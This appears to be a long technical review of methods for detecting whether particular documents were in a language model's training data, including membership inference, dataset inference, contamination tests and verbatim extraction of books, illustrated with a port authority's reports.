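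When the models were trained once on each text, with the amount of data recommended for their size, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. It did not rise steadily with model size. The highest value came from a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the model with a billion was 0.55. Repetition mattered more than size. The AUC was 0.74 for a model trained twice on half of a data set and 0.62 for one trained once on all of it. For another model, it rose from 0.57 to 0.80 over ten passes through the data. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were easier to detect.

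Verdicts on individual texts were unstable. For many texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and the verdict could change with the order of the training data. Even among the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, out of some 14 million, only 713 were members.

Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. The bound does not apply to every model, because their models were small by current standards and developers often repeat their most valued data in training.

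### OLMo-Detect

In *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested existing attacks on much larger models and took unusual care over matching. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their nine sources cover all three stages of its training: pretraining, a shorter "mid-training" phase on selected data, and the post-training that turns the model into an assistant.

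Shi and colleagues first looked for unseen texts from each source, either in a held-out portion or among documents that OLMo 2's developers had left out. Where the developers had kept only documents above a quality threshold, the researchers took non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it.

They then checked each candidate non-member against the whole training corpus and kept it only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) occurred there. In the texts they kept, an average of 5.31% of 13-grams occurred in the corpus.

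Finally, a search algorithm picked as many members as there were non-members in each source, between 113 and 1,040. It matched the two groups' word frequencies as closely as possible, while keeping their total lengths almost equal and, where dates were available, their spread of dates similar. To check the match, the researchers ran a text-only classifier like those of Das and colleagues. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source and averaged 0.50, so word choice alone no longer predicted membership.

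They tested 18 attacks, 15 that need no labeled examples and three that learn from known members and non-members. The best attack of each kind had an average AUC of 0.68. The best of the 15 was the zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest. The table compares some of these averages with Takahashi and Ishihara's results on WikiMIA.

| Attack | AUC on WikiMIA (LLaMA 30B) | Average AUC on OLMo-Detect |
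|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| zlib ratio | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% (K = 20 on WikiMIA) | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| DC-PDD | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ReCaLL | 0.91 | 0.46 |

The models differ, so small gaps between the columns mean little, but ReCaLL's drop is too large to dismiss. The method assumes that putting an unrelated passage before a text disturbs the model's predictions more for members than for non-members. On school mathematics problems, the passage instead served as a worked example and helped the model predict the members, and the AUC fell to 0.10. Min-K%++, which was meant to improve on Min-K%, averaged only 0.56. The best attack trained on labeled examples dropped from 0.68 to 0.61 when its examples came from the other eight sources, so it had mostly learned features of each source.

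The attacks worked much better on some kinds of data than on others. On three sets of curated mathematics, meaning problems compiled for the purpose rather than collected from the web, the better attacks had an average AUC of 0.86. On everything else they averaged 0.59, and on academic papers 0.50. Web pages about mathematics scored only 0.57, so mathematical content alone doesn't explain the difference. Shi and colleagues also looked at repetition. The problems in one of the mathematics sets were easier to detect than their web pages, even though the problems occurred only 1.5 times each in the training data and the web pages nine times. Repetition could still be part of the explanation, because two of the three sets draw on the same collection of school problems, GSM8K, in different formats, and a count of each text's own occurrences may miss the other version.

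Larger models were easier to attack, but the difference was small above 13 billion parameters. The average AUC of the better attacks that need no labels was 0.61 at 1 billion parameters, 0.68 at 13 billion and 0.69 at 32 billion. Results were similar on models other than OLMo 2. On the GSM8K problems, five of the attacks reached AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00 against the newer OLMo 3. On web text, their AUCs for three models from other developers were within 0.04 of those for OLMo 2 models of similar size.

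To test the effect of careless matching, Shi and colleagues replaced the members with randomly chosen ones on seven sources. The AUC of every attack they compared changed significantly on at least three sources, by as much as 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable, so poor controls can either hide exposure or falsely suggest it. On web mathematics, for example, the mismatch raised the AUC of the loss by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib ratio by 0.31.

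One step in the matching may have inflated the attacks' scores, including the 0.68. Duan and colleagues found that keeping only non-members with at most 20% overlap in 7-grams raised the AUC of the loss on Wikipedia from 0.52 to 0.67, because the remaining texts were unusually unlike the training data. OLMo-Detect applies a similar filter to its non-members but not to its members. The text-only classifier might not detect this difference, because it uses only the words in a text, not whether its phrases occur elsewhere in the training data.

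Even at face value, an AUC of 0.68 is weak evidence about one document. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 16% of members. A positive result would then multiply the odds of membership by only about three, compared with 18 for the exact reproduction of 50 tokens in Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. The port authority would also have to know where the 5% threshold lies, and some researchers argue that only a random holdout can establish that. Pooling weak scores across many documents makes them more useful, and Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only with such pooling.

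### Newer attacks

Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, proposed one of the most recent scores in September 2026. A low loss means less, they argue, where the model was sure of itself anyway. They therefore subtract half of the model's entropy, its uncertainty over the next token, from the loss of each token:

score = average of (loss of the token − 0.5 × entropy at that position)

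The average covers only the first occurrence of each distinct token, because repetition makes later occurrences easier to predict. The name comes from physics, where free energy is also an energy minus a multiple of an entropy.

On WikiMIA, the new score had an average AUC of 0.70, against 0.68 for the next best. Results on WikiMIA can't show whether the score detects training, but Ke and colleagues also tested it on Duan and colleagues' matched collection, where it averaged 0.60, against about 0.59 for both the plain loss and the zlib ratio. Much of that average comes from GitHub code. On the largest Pythia model, the new score had an AUC of 0.87 on code but 0.55 on general web text. The set-up evidently matters more than which attack is used, since for the same size of model, the zlib ratio had an AUC of 0.85 on code in this study but 0.69 in Duan and colleagues' original study, which used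 a version of the model trained on deduplicated data.

In a controlled experiment, Ke and colleagues took 111 recent Wikipedia texts and trained a model repeatedly on 56 of them. After eight exposures, their score had an AUC 3 percentage points higher than the loss did. This suggests that entropy carries some extra information, at least after repeated exposure.

Ke and colleagues did not report results on OLMo-Detect, and there is reason to doubt the advantage would hold there. Min-K%++ also compares a token's loss with the entropy at its position, since its μₜ is the entropy with the sign reversed, and it did much worse than Min-K% on OLMo-Detect.

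With white-box access, a tester can also use the method in *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), which changes the model's weights by one small step that makes an answer less likely and measures how far the activations shift. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues report large gains over earlier attacks, but on models they had trained further to memorize the members. Their non-members were questions about events too recent for the model to know, or questions paired with false answers. A test could separate these from the members by date or truth, so the gains do not show that the method would work on ordinary training data.

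### Near-duplicates

All of these error rates depend on classifying each text as either in the training data or not. Suppose the training data does not contain the port's annual report but does contain a press release that repeats ten of its sentences, or an earlier draft with two typing errors. The report is a non-member under the strict definition in either case. The definition of exposure used here includes close variants, so the draft counts as exposure to the report, but it is debatable whether the press release does.

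Held-out texts often overlap with training texts. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the 7-grams in the Pile's held-out texts also occurred in its training part. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for biomedical papers and 76.9% for GitHub code. Shi and colleagues had to leave out two sources, scientific papers from the arXiv server and a collection of mathematical proofs and code, because no candidates from either source passed the 13-gram filter.

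Researchers must therefore decide how much a non-member may overlap with the training data, and their limits differ. Duan and colleagues' collection allows up to 80% of 13-grams to overlap, while OLMo-Detect requires less than 20%. As the Wikipedia figures above show, a stricter limit can make the same attack on the same model look considerably better.

The attacks separate members from non-members in a way that fits neither definition. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in member texts of up to 200 words with a random one. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members as members, the loss attack flagged none of the altered texts. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, it flagged at most 2.5% of the texts. So if the port tests its final report but the model trained on a slightly different draft, a negative result may be poor evidence that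 the model never saw the content.

### Membership and learning

Even with a perfect test and an agreed definition of membership, a positive result would prove only that the port's report was in the training data. The model might still not have learned how many containers the port handled.

The papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted gained 0.0232 per token in log-probability over their matched controls. Over a report of 10,000 tokens, the same gain would add up to roughly 232, whereas learning the container total in the earlier example added only about 10. The model could gain the full 232 from the report's standard phrases, headings and directors' names without learning the container total. If it learned only that total, the average log-probability would rise by about 0.001 per token, which no attack on a single document could detect.

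A high membership score also doesn't mean that the model can reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 713 members among their 1,000 highest-scoring texts, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even the easiest text would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li's models had memorized biographies that a membership test would presumably have detected easily, but they could answer almost no questions about them.

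A perfectly reliable negative result would be just as limited, because a model that never trained on the report may still have learned its container total from a newspaper.

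## Tests on a whole collection of documents

The port authority may care more about everything it has published than about one annual report. A developer that collected one document from the authority's website probably collected the others too, so a test can pool the evidence from all of them. A signal that is too weak to be useful for one document can become strong evidence when it is pooled across a thousand.

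Suppose a membership score has an AUC of 0.55. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the averages of the two groups lie only 0.18 standard deviations apart. With *n* independent texts in each group, the gap between the averages, measured in units of its own sampling error, is

z = d × √(n / 2)

where *d* is the gap in standard deviations. With 100 texts in each group, z is about 1.3, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. With 1,000 texts, z is about 4, and the probability drops to about 1 in 30,000. Statisticians call this probability the p-value.

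The same arithmetic makes every other difference between the two groups easier to detect. With 1,000 texts in each group, a gap of 0.08 standard deviations (an AUC of 0.52) is enough for a p-value below 0.05. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes testing a whole set as a much easier statistical problem than testing one text, which is true only if exposure is the only difference between the groups.

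### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, built a test on this principle. The owner of the documents supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a comparison set of the same kind, which the developer cannot have seen. A novelist, for example, could compare published chapters with unpublished drafts. The test then works as follows:

1. Split each set at random into a part A and a part B.
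2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in part A, including the loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio, comparisons with reference models and the effect of adding typing errors.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts from these scores whether a text belongs to the suspect set (labeled 0) or the comparison set (labeled 1).
4. Apply the regression to part B and use a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to check whether the suspect texts get lower values.

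The procedure uses a regression because no single score works on every kind of text. For example, a score based on replacing words with synonyms separated members from non-members well on philosophy papers but did worse than chance on medical abstracts. Part B has to be separate from part A because a regression with 52 inputs will always find some pattern in part A. Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random splits and combine the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₀). Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just under their threshold of 0.1.

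Maini and colleagues tested the method on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and all 20 sources in the Pile. Comparing training texts with held-out texts gave p-values below 0.1 for every source, and comparing two sets of held-out texts never did. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the sources, and 1,000 for all of them. Since the method needs token probabilities, they expect a trusted third party to run it when the model is closed.

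The makers of the Pile had set aside the held-out texts themselves, and few owners of documents have anything comparable. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that the test can give a false positive even when the comparison texts closely resemble the suspect ones. They randomly divided one blogger's posts into a training group, a suspect group and a comparison group, and fine-tuned a Pythia model (trained it further) on the training group alone. Dataset inference wrongly reported that the model had trained on the suspect group, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A classifier that saw only the text could hardly distinguish the suspect group from the comparison group, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59.

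Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to differences in topic between posts, which mattered more as they took more passages from each post. The t-test treats passages as independent, but passages from one post share a subject and vocabulary, so a chance imbalance between posts looks like a systematic difference. If the port authority cut 40 annual reports into 1,000 passages, it would have closer to 40 independent observations than 1,000. Averaging the scores within each report before the t-test would avoid this error, but the test would lose much of its apparent power. An owner could also exploit this weakness by supplying a mismatched comparison set.

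### Synthetic comparison text

Zhao and colleagues proposed a "post-hoc" variant for owners who have no comparison set. It cuts the documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them and fine-tunes a separate language model on some of them. This model then generates a new ending for each remaining passage from its opening. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings the comparison set. Asking GPT-4 for paraphrases instead worked badly. A classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The AUC for the generated endings was 0.52.

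Even 0.52 can be too much for a pooled test, so the method also estimates how much of the difference comes from the text itself. It trains two classifiers to recognize generated endings. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the audited model's membership scores. If c is the probability a classifier gives that an ending is generated, then for each pair of endings

advantage = [c_both(generated) − c_both(real)] − [c_text(generated) − c_text(real)]

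Suppose the text-only classifier gives the generated ending 0.52 and the real one 0.48, while the classifier with both kinds of information gives 0.57 and 0.45. The advantage is 0.12 − 0.04, or 0.08. A t-test then checks whether the average advantage over 1,000 pairs is above zero.

The audited model's scores could help identify generated text even if the model had never seen the originals, because generated text tends to be simpler and therefore more probable. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by restricting the scores' weights, so that a score counts only to the extent that it indicates greater familiarity with the real endings than with the generated ones.

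They tried the method on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and 16 sources from the Pile, each with a training set and an unseen set. At a threshold of 0.05, all 32 results were correct. But four of the unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used would have produced four false positives.

### The order of the examples

A benchmark is a public set of questions for comparing models, usually published as a file with the questions in a fixed order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses that order to test for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in the training data. If the order is arbitrary, statisticians call the questions exchangeable, and a model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other.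 A model that was trained on the file may do so, because it may have learned which question follows which.

The simplest version of the test computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in *m* random orders:

p = (number of random orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published order beats all of 99 random ones, p is 0.01. No result can be lower with 99 shuffles, and a p-value of one in a million would take a million model runs. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into blocks of consecutive questions and compute for each block

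s = log P(published order) − average log P(random orders)

A t-test then checks whether the average of *s* over the blocks is above zero. Both sides of the comparison contain the same questions, so differences in date or style cannot cause a false positive.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets that they had shuffled themselves. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four appearances, so a developer may have included a file once even if the test result is negative.

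Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in the open models they audited. The lowest p-value for a single benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, and they considered it borderline given how many tests they had run. MMLU was harder to test. They excluded 14 of its 57 files because the test also flagged them for GPT-2, which predates MMLU, or for a model trained only on biomedical text, which suggests that the order of the questions in those files was probably not arbitrary.

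*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, at a threshold of 0.001. Such a result is reliable only if the test's assumption about order holds. If a file keeps several questions about one passage together, any model will assign the original order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it never trained on the file.

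The port's annual reports don't meet this condition, since a model can work out that the 2023 report comes before the 2024 one. The test would suit a list of questions and answers about the port if the authority shuffled the list before publishing it. Oren and colleagues recommend that all dataset makers shuffle their data before publishing it and say publicly that they did.

### Adding text from the same collection

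Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. It needs token probabilities but no comparison set. For each text *x* in the collection, the tester computes the average log-probability of its tokens twice, once for the text alone and once with another randomly chosen text from the collection in front of it:

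Δ(x) = average log p(x after another text) − average log p(x alone)

The CoDeC score is the share of passages for which Δ is negative. If the added text makes 870 of 1,000 passages less probable, the score is 87%.

The added text usually helps a model that has never seen the collection, because it shows the collection's format, vocabulary and subject. It gives little help to a model that trained on the collection, and can interfere with that model's memory of the exact wording. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence. They recommend comparing several models on the same collection, because some unseen collections are so varied that the added text acts as noise and the score approaches 60%.

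Across 13 models with public training data, CoDeC separated training collections from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for the zlib ratio. But the unseen collections were all newer than the models' training data, and many contained a different kind of text. The training collections included Wikipedia and GitHub code, while the unseen ones included mathematics problems, a computer's system log and an internal chat log. Fine-tuning gave better evidence because it changed whether a model had seen a collection without changing the collection's text. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned models on a collection, the collection's CoDeC score rose above 90% every time.

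However, a model fine-tuned on MMLU questions also scored high on MMLU questions it had not seen, so Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove that a collection was in the training data. Similarly, a model trained on the port's older reports might score high on a new one.

CoDeC can also miss exposure. A collection of near-identical texts gets a low score whether or not the model trained on it, because each text helps predict the others. Annual reports that repeat the same standard phrases come close to this case. The score was useless for one model, GPT-OSS 20B. It exceeded 99% on every collection because training for chat and reasoning had made the model tend to break off the text and start a dialogue.

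### Results on benchmarks

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tested dataset inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC on 25 models, outside the conditions their inventors had chosen. Of 335 outcomes, 201 (60%) were correct, with inconclusive CoDeC scores counted as failures.

Benchmarks are far smaller than the sources in the Pile, so one experiment limited each test to 2,000 documents per set. It tested Pythia models of four sizes on four of those sources. For each source, the models had trained on one set of documents but not the other, giving 16 cases with exposure and 16 without.

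| Test | Exposures detected (of 16) | False positives (of 16) | Correct (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Post-hoc variant, 2,000 documents | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Post-hoc variant, full-scale data | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| CoDeC | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The post-hoc variant got 12 of the 32 right, fewer than the 16 that a test that never flagged anything would get. Two thousand documents were too few to train a good generator, so the text-only classifier could tell real endings from generated ones, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. This difference hid any effect of exposure. When Zarzecki and colleagues used texts from Zhao and colleagues' generator, which had been trained on nearly all of each source, the classifier's AUC dropped to between 0.51 and 0.57. The post-hoc variant then produced no false positives, but it still missed more than half of the exposures.

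CoDeC flagged every set. On general web text, its scores were 86–88% for documents in the training data and 84–86% for unseen ones. On European Parliament proceedings, unseen documents scored slightly higher than training documents.

Dataset inference did well here because the Pile's held-out texts make a good comparison set. Its four misses were all on general web text. In a second experiment, Zarzecki and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training data included the training questions of GSM8K but not those of MMLU or DROP, a reading comprehension test. They used each benchmark's test questions as the comparison set, as an outside auditor might. Dataset inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, probably because a benchmark's training and test questions differ slightly in difficulty or in how its makers collected them. Since it also flagged the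 two benchmarks the model had not trained on, its correct result for GSM8K is no evidence that it detected exposure.

CoDeC's scores depended more on the model's size than on its training. For the GSM8K training questions, the score fell from 86% at 1 billion parameters to 56% at 7 billion and 17% at 13 billion, although all three models had trained on them. At 7 billion parameters, CoDeC flagged the unseen test questions but not the training questions.

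Dataset inference made both kinds of error on more specialized models. It failed to detect the training questions of a medical licensing benchmark in every medical model that Zarzecki and colleagues tried. In a family of Polish models, it flagged the data for alignment, the final stage of training, even in the five base versions that had not yet reached that stage.

### A black-box version of the context test

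CoDeC needs token probabilities, which most commercial providers withhold. Dubiński and Cygert were also among the authors of a version that works from text output alone. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, published it in November 2026. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document and asks for the next token, once with similar documents from the same collection in front and once without. At each position, the added context can correct a wrong prediction, spoil a right one or do neither. Positions where it does neither don't count. The score is

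S = spoiled predictions / (spoiled predictions + corrected predictions)

In a patent text from the Pile, the context corrected 2 of a small Pythia model's predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong, for a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, it corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, for a score of 0.09.

Adding context changes the model's prediction at only about 10% of positions, so querying all of them would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues query at most 16 positions per document. They choose positions where the preceding words also occur in the added context, starting with the longest matches, because the context is most likely to affect the prediction there. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 queries.

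The method separated training collections from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.952 on 11 open base models (models without chat training). CoDeC, using token probabilities, reached 0.961, and a test of whether the model can continue a document word for word reached 0.732. With thresholds set on the other models, the method detected 116 of 129 training collections and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones, counting each collection once per model. Scores for single documents were much less reliable, with an AUC of 0.78.

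### Different collections and two halves of one

CoDeC looks nearly perfect in one of these studies and almost worthless in the other, but the studies tested it on different tasks. Lau and colleagues compared sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub with later collections of news, patents and exam questions. Zarzecki and colleagues compared documents from the same source. Lau and colleagues argue that splitting a single source is poorly suited to testing for contamination of a whole corpus, because the two halves share so many phrases. But that similarity also makes the split informative about exposure to particular documents, since the halves differ in little besides whether the model was exposed to them.

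Collections that differ in origin or date are easier to separate partly because of distribution shift. A text-only classifier distinguished Lau and colleagues' training collections from the unseen ones with an AUC of 0.718. But at a false positive rate of 5%, it identified none of the training collections, while the black-box test identified 89%, so the differences the classifier detected cannot explain the whole result.

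Two further experiments show that the black-box test responds to training. Lau and colleagues fine-tuned models on random subsets of 16 collections that were too recent to be in the Pile. Because the subsets were random, date and style could not systematically favor either the collections used for fine-tuning or those left out. The black-box test's AUC was 0.858 and CoDeC's was 0.951. The zlib ratio's AUC was 0.550, down from 0.759 in the main comparison, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from differences between the collections.

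The other experiment used GSM8K and a set of programming problems, which a text classifier can tell apart perfectly. When a model had trained on neither set or on both, the black-box test scored the two sets similarly, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53. When the model had trained on either set alone, that set scored much higher, and the AUC was about 0.95.

Fine-tuning on a few collections leaves a stronger trace than including them in a huge body of pretraining data, so these figures may overstate how well the score works for pretraining. Neither experiment tested whether the score could separate documents a model saw from unseen documents in the same collection. CoDeC failed to do that on the Pile, and it gave high scores to unseen MMLU questions when the model had trained on other MMLU questions. A high score on a context test is therefore evidence that a model trained on this kind of text, perhaps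 including the corpus. To show that the model trained on the port's published documents in particular, the authority would need dataset inference and a comparison set that it had picked at random and held back before publishing the rest.

### Commercial models

Lau and colleagues also tried the black-box test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They used competition problems and Reddit posts from 2026 as controls. Only the developers know what these models trained on, but old Wikipedia text and well-known benchmarks should have scored well above the controls. They did not do so consistently on any of the five models.

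The test did not work on the Claude models because it depends on the model continuing the document. The researchers tried to encourage this by using prefill, which lets a user write the beginning of the model's reply, to start the reply with the document text. Without added context, about 93% of the replies were still in the voice of an assistant responding to a user. The models produced the document's true next token at only about 1% of positions. The score therefore mostly reflected whether the added context made the model more or less likely to continue the text. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 1.00 on a set of mathematics problems came from three changed predictions in a single document.

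The DeepSeek and Kimi scores for text the models had probably seen were close to their scores for the controls. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 on Wikipedia text from the Pile, below its scores of 0.48 on the new Reddit posts and 0.52 on the new competition problems. Lau and colleagues attribute this to the models' skill, because a strong model predicts common text almost perfectly with or without context, so few predictions change and the score depends on a handful of positions. The developers of the two newest models have not published cutoff dates, so those models may also have trained on some of the controls. Better models are likely to make the test even less sensitive, and some providers have already withdrawn prefill from their newer models.

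## Completing or recognizing the original wording

The port authority could also test whether the model can produce or recognize the report's exact wording. It could give the model the start of a paragraph and check whether it writes the rest, ask it to fill in a missing word, or ask it to pick the real paragraph from several paraphrases. A model is very unlikely to complete a long paragraph by luck, but it can easily fail even when it has memorized the text. The other two tasks can detect weaker memories, but a model can get some of the answers right by guessing.

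### The probability of an exact completion

A completion test splits a passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. In the simplest version, the model continues the prefix by always adding its most likely next token, and the tester checks whether the result matches the suffix exactly, so a single different token fails the test. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that a Pythia model continued correctly for 36 tokens. The model ranked the correct 37th token second, so it produced a different one and never returned to the original text.

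Chatbots usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. When Hayes and colleagues let the model choose in this way among its 40 likeliest tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix. This chance, *p*, is the product of the suffix's token probabilities, so a tester with gray-box access can compute it without generating any text. The chance of at least one exact match in *n* independent attempts is

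1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.162, six attempts give a 65% chance of a match, and it takes 14 to exceed 90%.

Allowing repeated attempts reveals much more memorization. Hayes and colleagues tested a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 emails from its training data. A single attempt per email extracted 1.3% of them, while unlimited attempts could extract about 9%. Pythia 1B showed more memorization than GPT-Neo 1.3B on single attempts, but less when the researchers counted repeated attempts.

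A long exact match is strong evidence of memorization because the token probabilities multiply. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90% produces the whole suffix only 0.5% of the time. At 20% per token, which is a high estimate for unseen prose, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁵.

The passage has to be unpredictable as well as long. If a paragraph about accounting standards is so formulaic that a model gives each token a 95% probability, it will complete the paragraph about 8% of the time without having seen the report. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that OLMo 2 1B could complete the openings of many documents in its training data, especially software licenses and other boilerplate. The port authority should therefore test paragraphs with unusual wording, names or figures.

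### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books 14 models had memorized. Anyone can download the weights of these models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of the developers are known to have used for training. The researchers drew half of the 200 at random. The rest included popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of Llama. (Parties to such lawsuits also dispute whether a model that has memorized a book contains a copy of it.)

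For each book, they took the first 100 tokens and computed the probability of the second 50 given the first 50. They then moved forward ten characters and repeated the calculation until the end of the book, which takes about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. The result for the whole book is

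coverage = characters in at least one extractable suffix ÷ all characters in the book

Most models had memorized almost nothing of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table uses stricter thresholds than 0.1% to compare the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
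| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, so an average over the whole collection would have hidden the exceptions. Models of similar size also differed. Coverage of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1% threshold was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model.

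In the most extreme case, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few characters of *Harry Potter*, and used an algorithm to search for the most probable continuation. They gave it no more of the book except chapter headings where the output would otherwise have ended. The output was a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

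To check for false positives, the researchers tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the training data ended. In one of these novels, leaving aside the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of about 62,000 suffixes reached a probability of one in a quadrillion. The 0.1% threshold is therefore very cautious.

Second, they tested Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could complete text in only four places. These were famous quotations that it had probably learned elsewhere, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. To show that a model was exposed to a particular document, an auditor should therefore search for other copies of each extractable passage and rely on the passages that appear nowhere else. The port authority should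 leave out any sentence that it also used in a press release.

### Failed completions

A low coverage figure may only mean that the prefixes were too short. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. But the researchers could not extract parts of some books, however long the prefixes they supplied.

With commercial chatbots, a failed completion is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the text, because developers train them to converse and try to stop them from reciting copyrighted works. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on articles that it had reproduced almost word for word, according to a lawsuit by the *New York Times*. By May 2024 it no longer did so, probably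 because of further training or output filters.

A text can be in a model even if the chatbot doesn't reproduce it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied extraction from commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models from three developers could reproduce most of the text of some copyrighted books despite protections against doing so. If a chatbot declines to continue the port's report, or continues it with different text, the authority has learned almost nothing about whether the report was in the training data.

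### Completing texts removed from the training data

A successful completion can also mislead, because a model can complete a passage exactly without having trained on an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for about 152,000 documents. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

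The researchers searched the original data for a few of the surviving passages, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates of every one. When they also deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% of completions survived. Many of these followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Exposure includes close variants, so most of the 40% are probably not false positives. But if the port authority reuses whole paragraphs from year to year, a model trained only on its 2023 report may complete much of the 2024 report.

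A second experiment shows that a model can learn to complete a text without training on an intact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose texts too recent for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions, they replaced every second token with a random one. After brief fine-tuning on such versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original. A developer who searched that training data for runs of, say, 13 matching tokens would find none and could honestly report that the text was absent.

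### Filling in a missing word

*Speak, Memory* (2023), by Chang and colleagues, introduced an easier test called the name cloze. The tester takes a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains exactly one name, hides the name and asks the model for it. Because the passage contains no other names, a model that doesn't know the book has almost no clues to the answer. The test also needs only text output, which mattered because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for ChatGPT or GPT-4 at the time.

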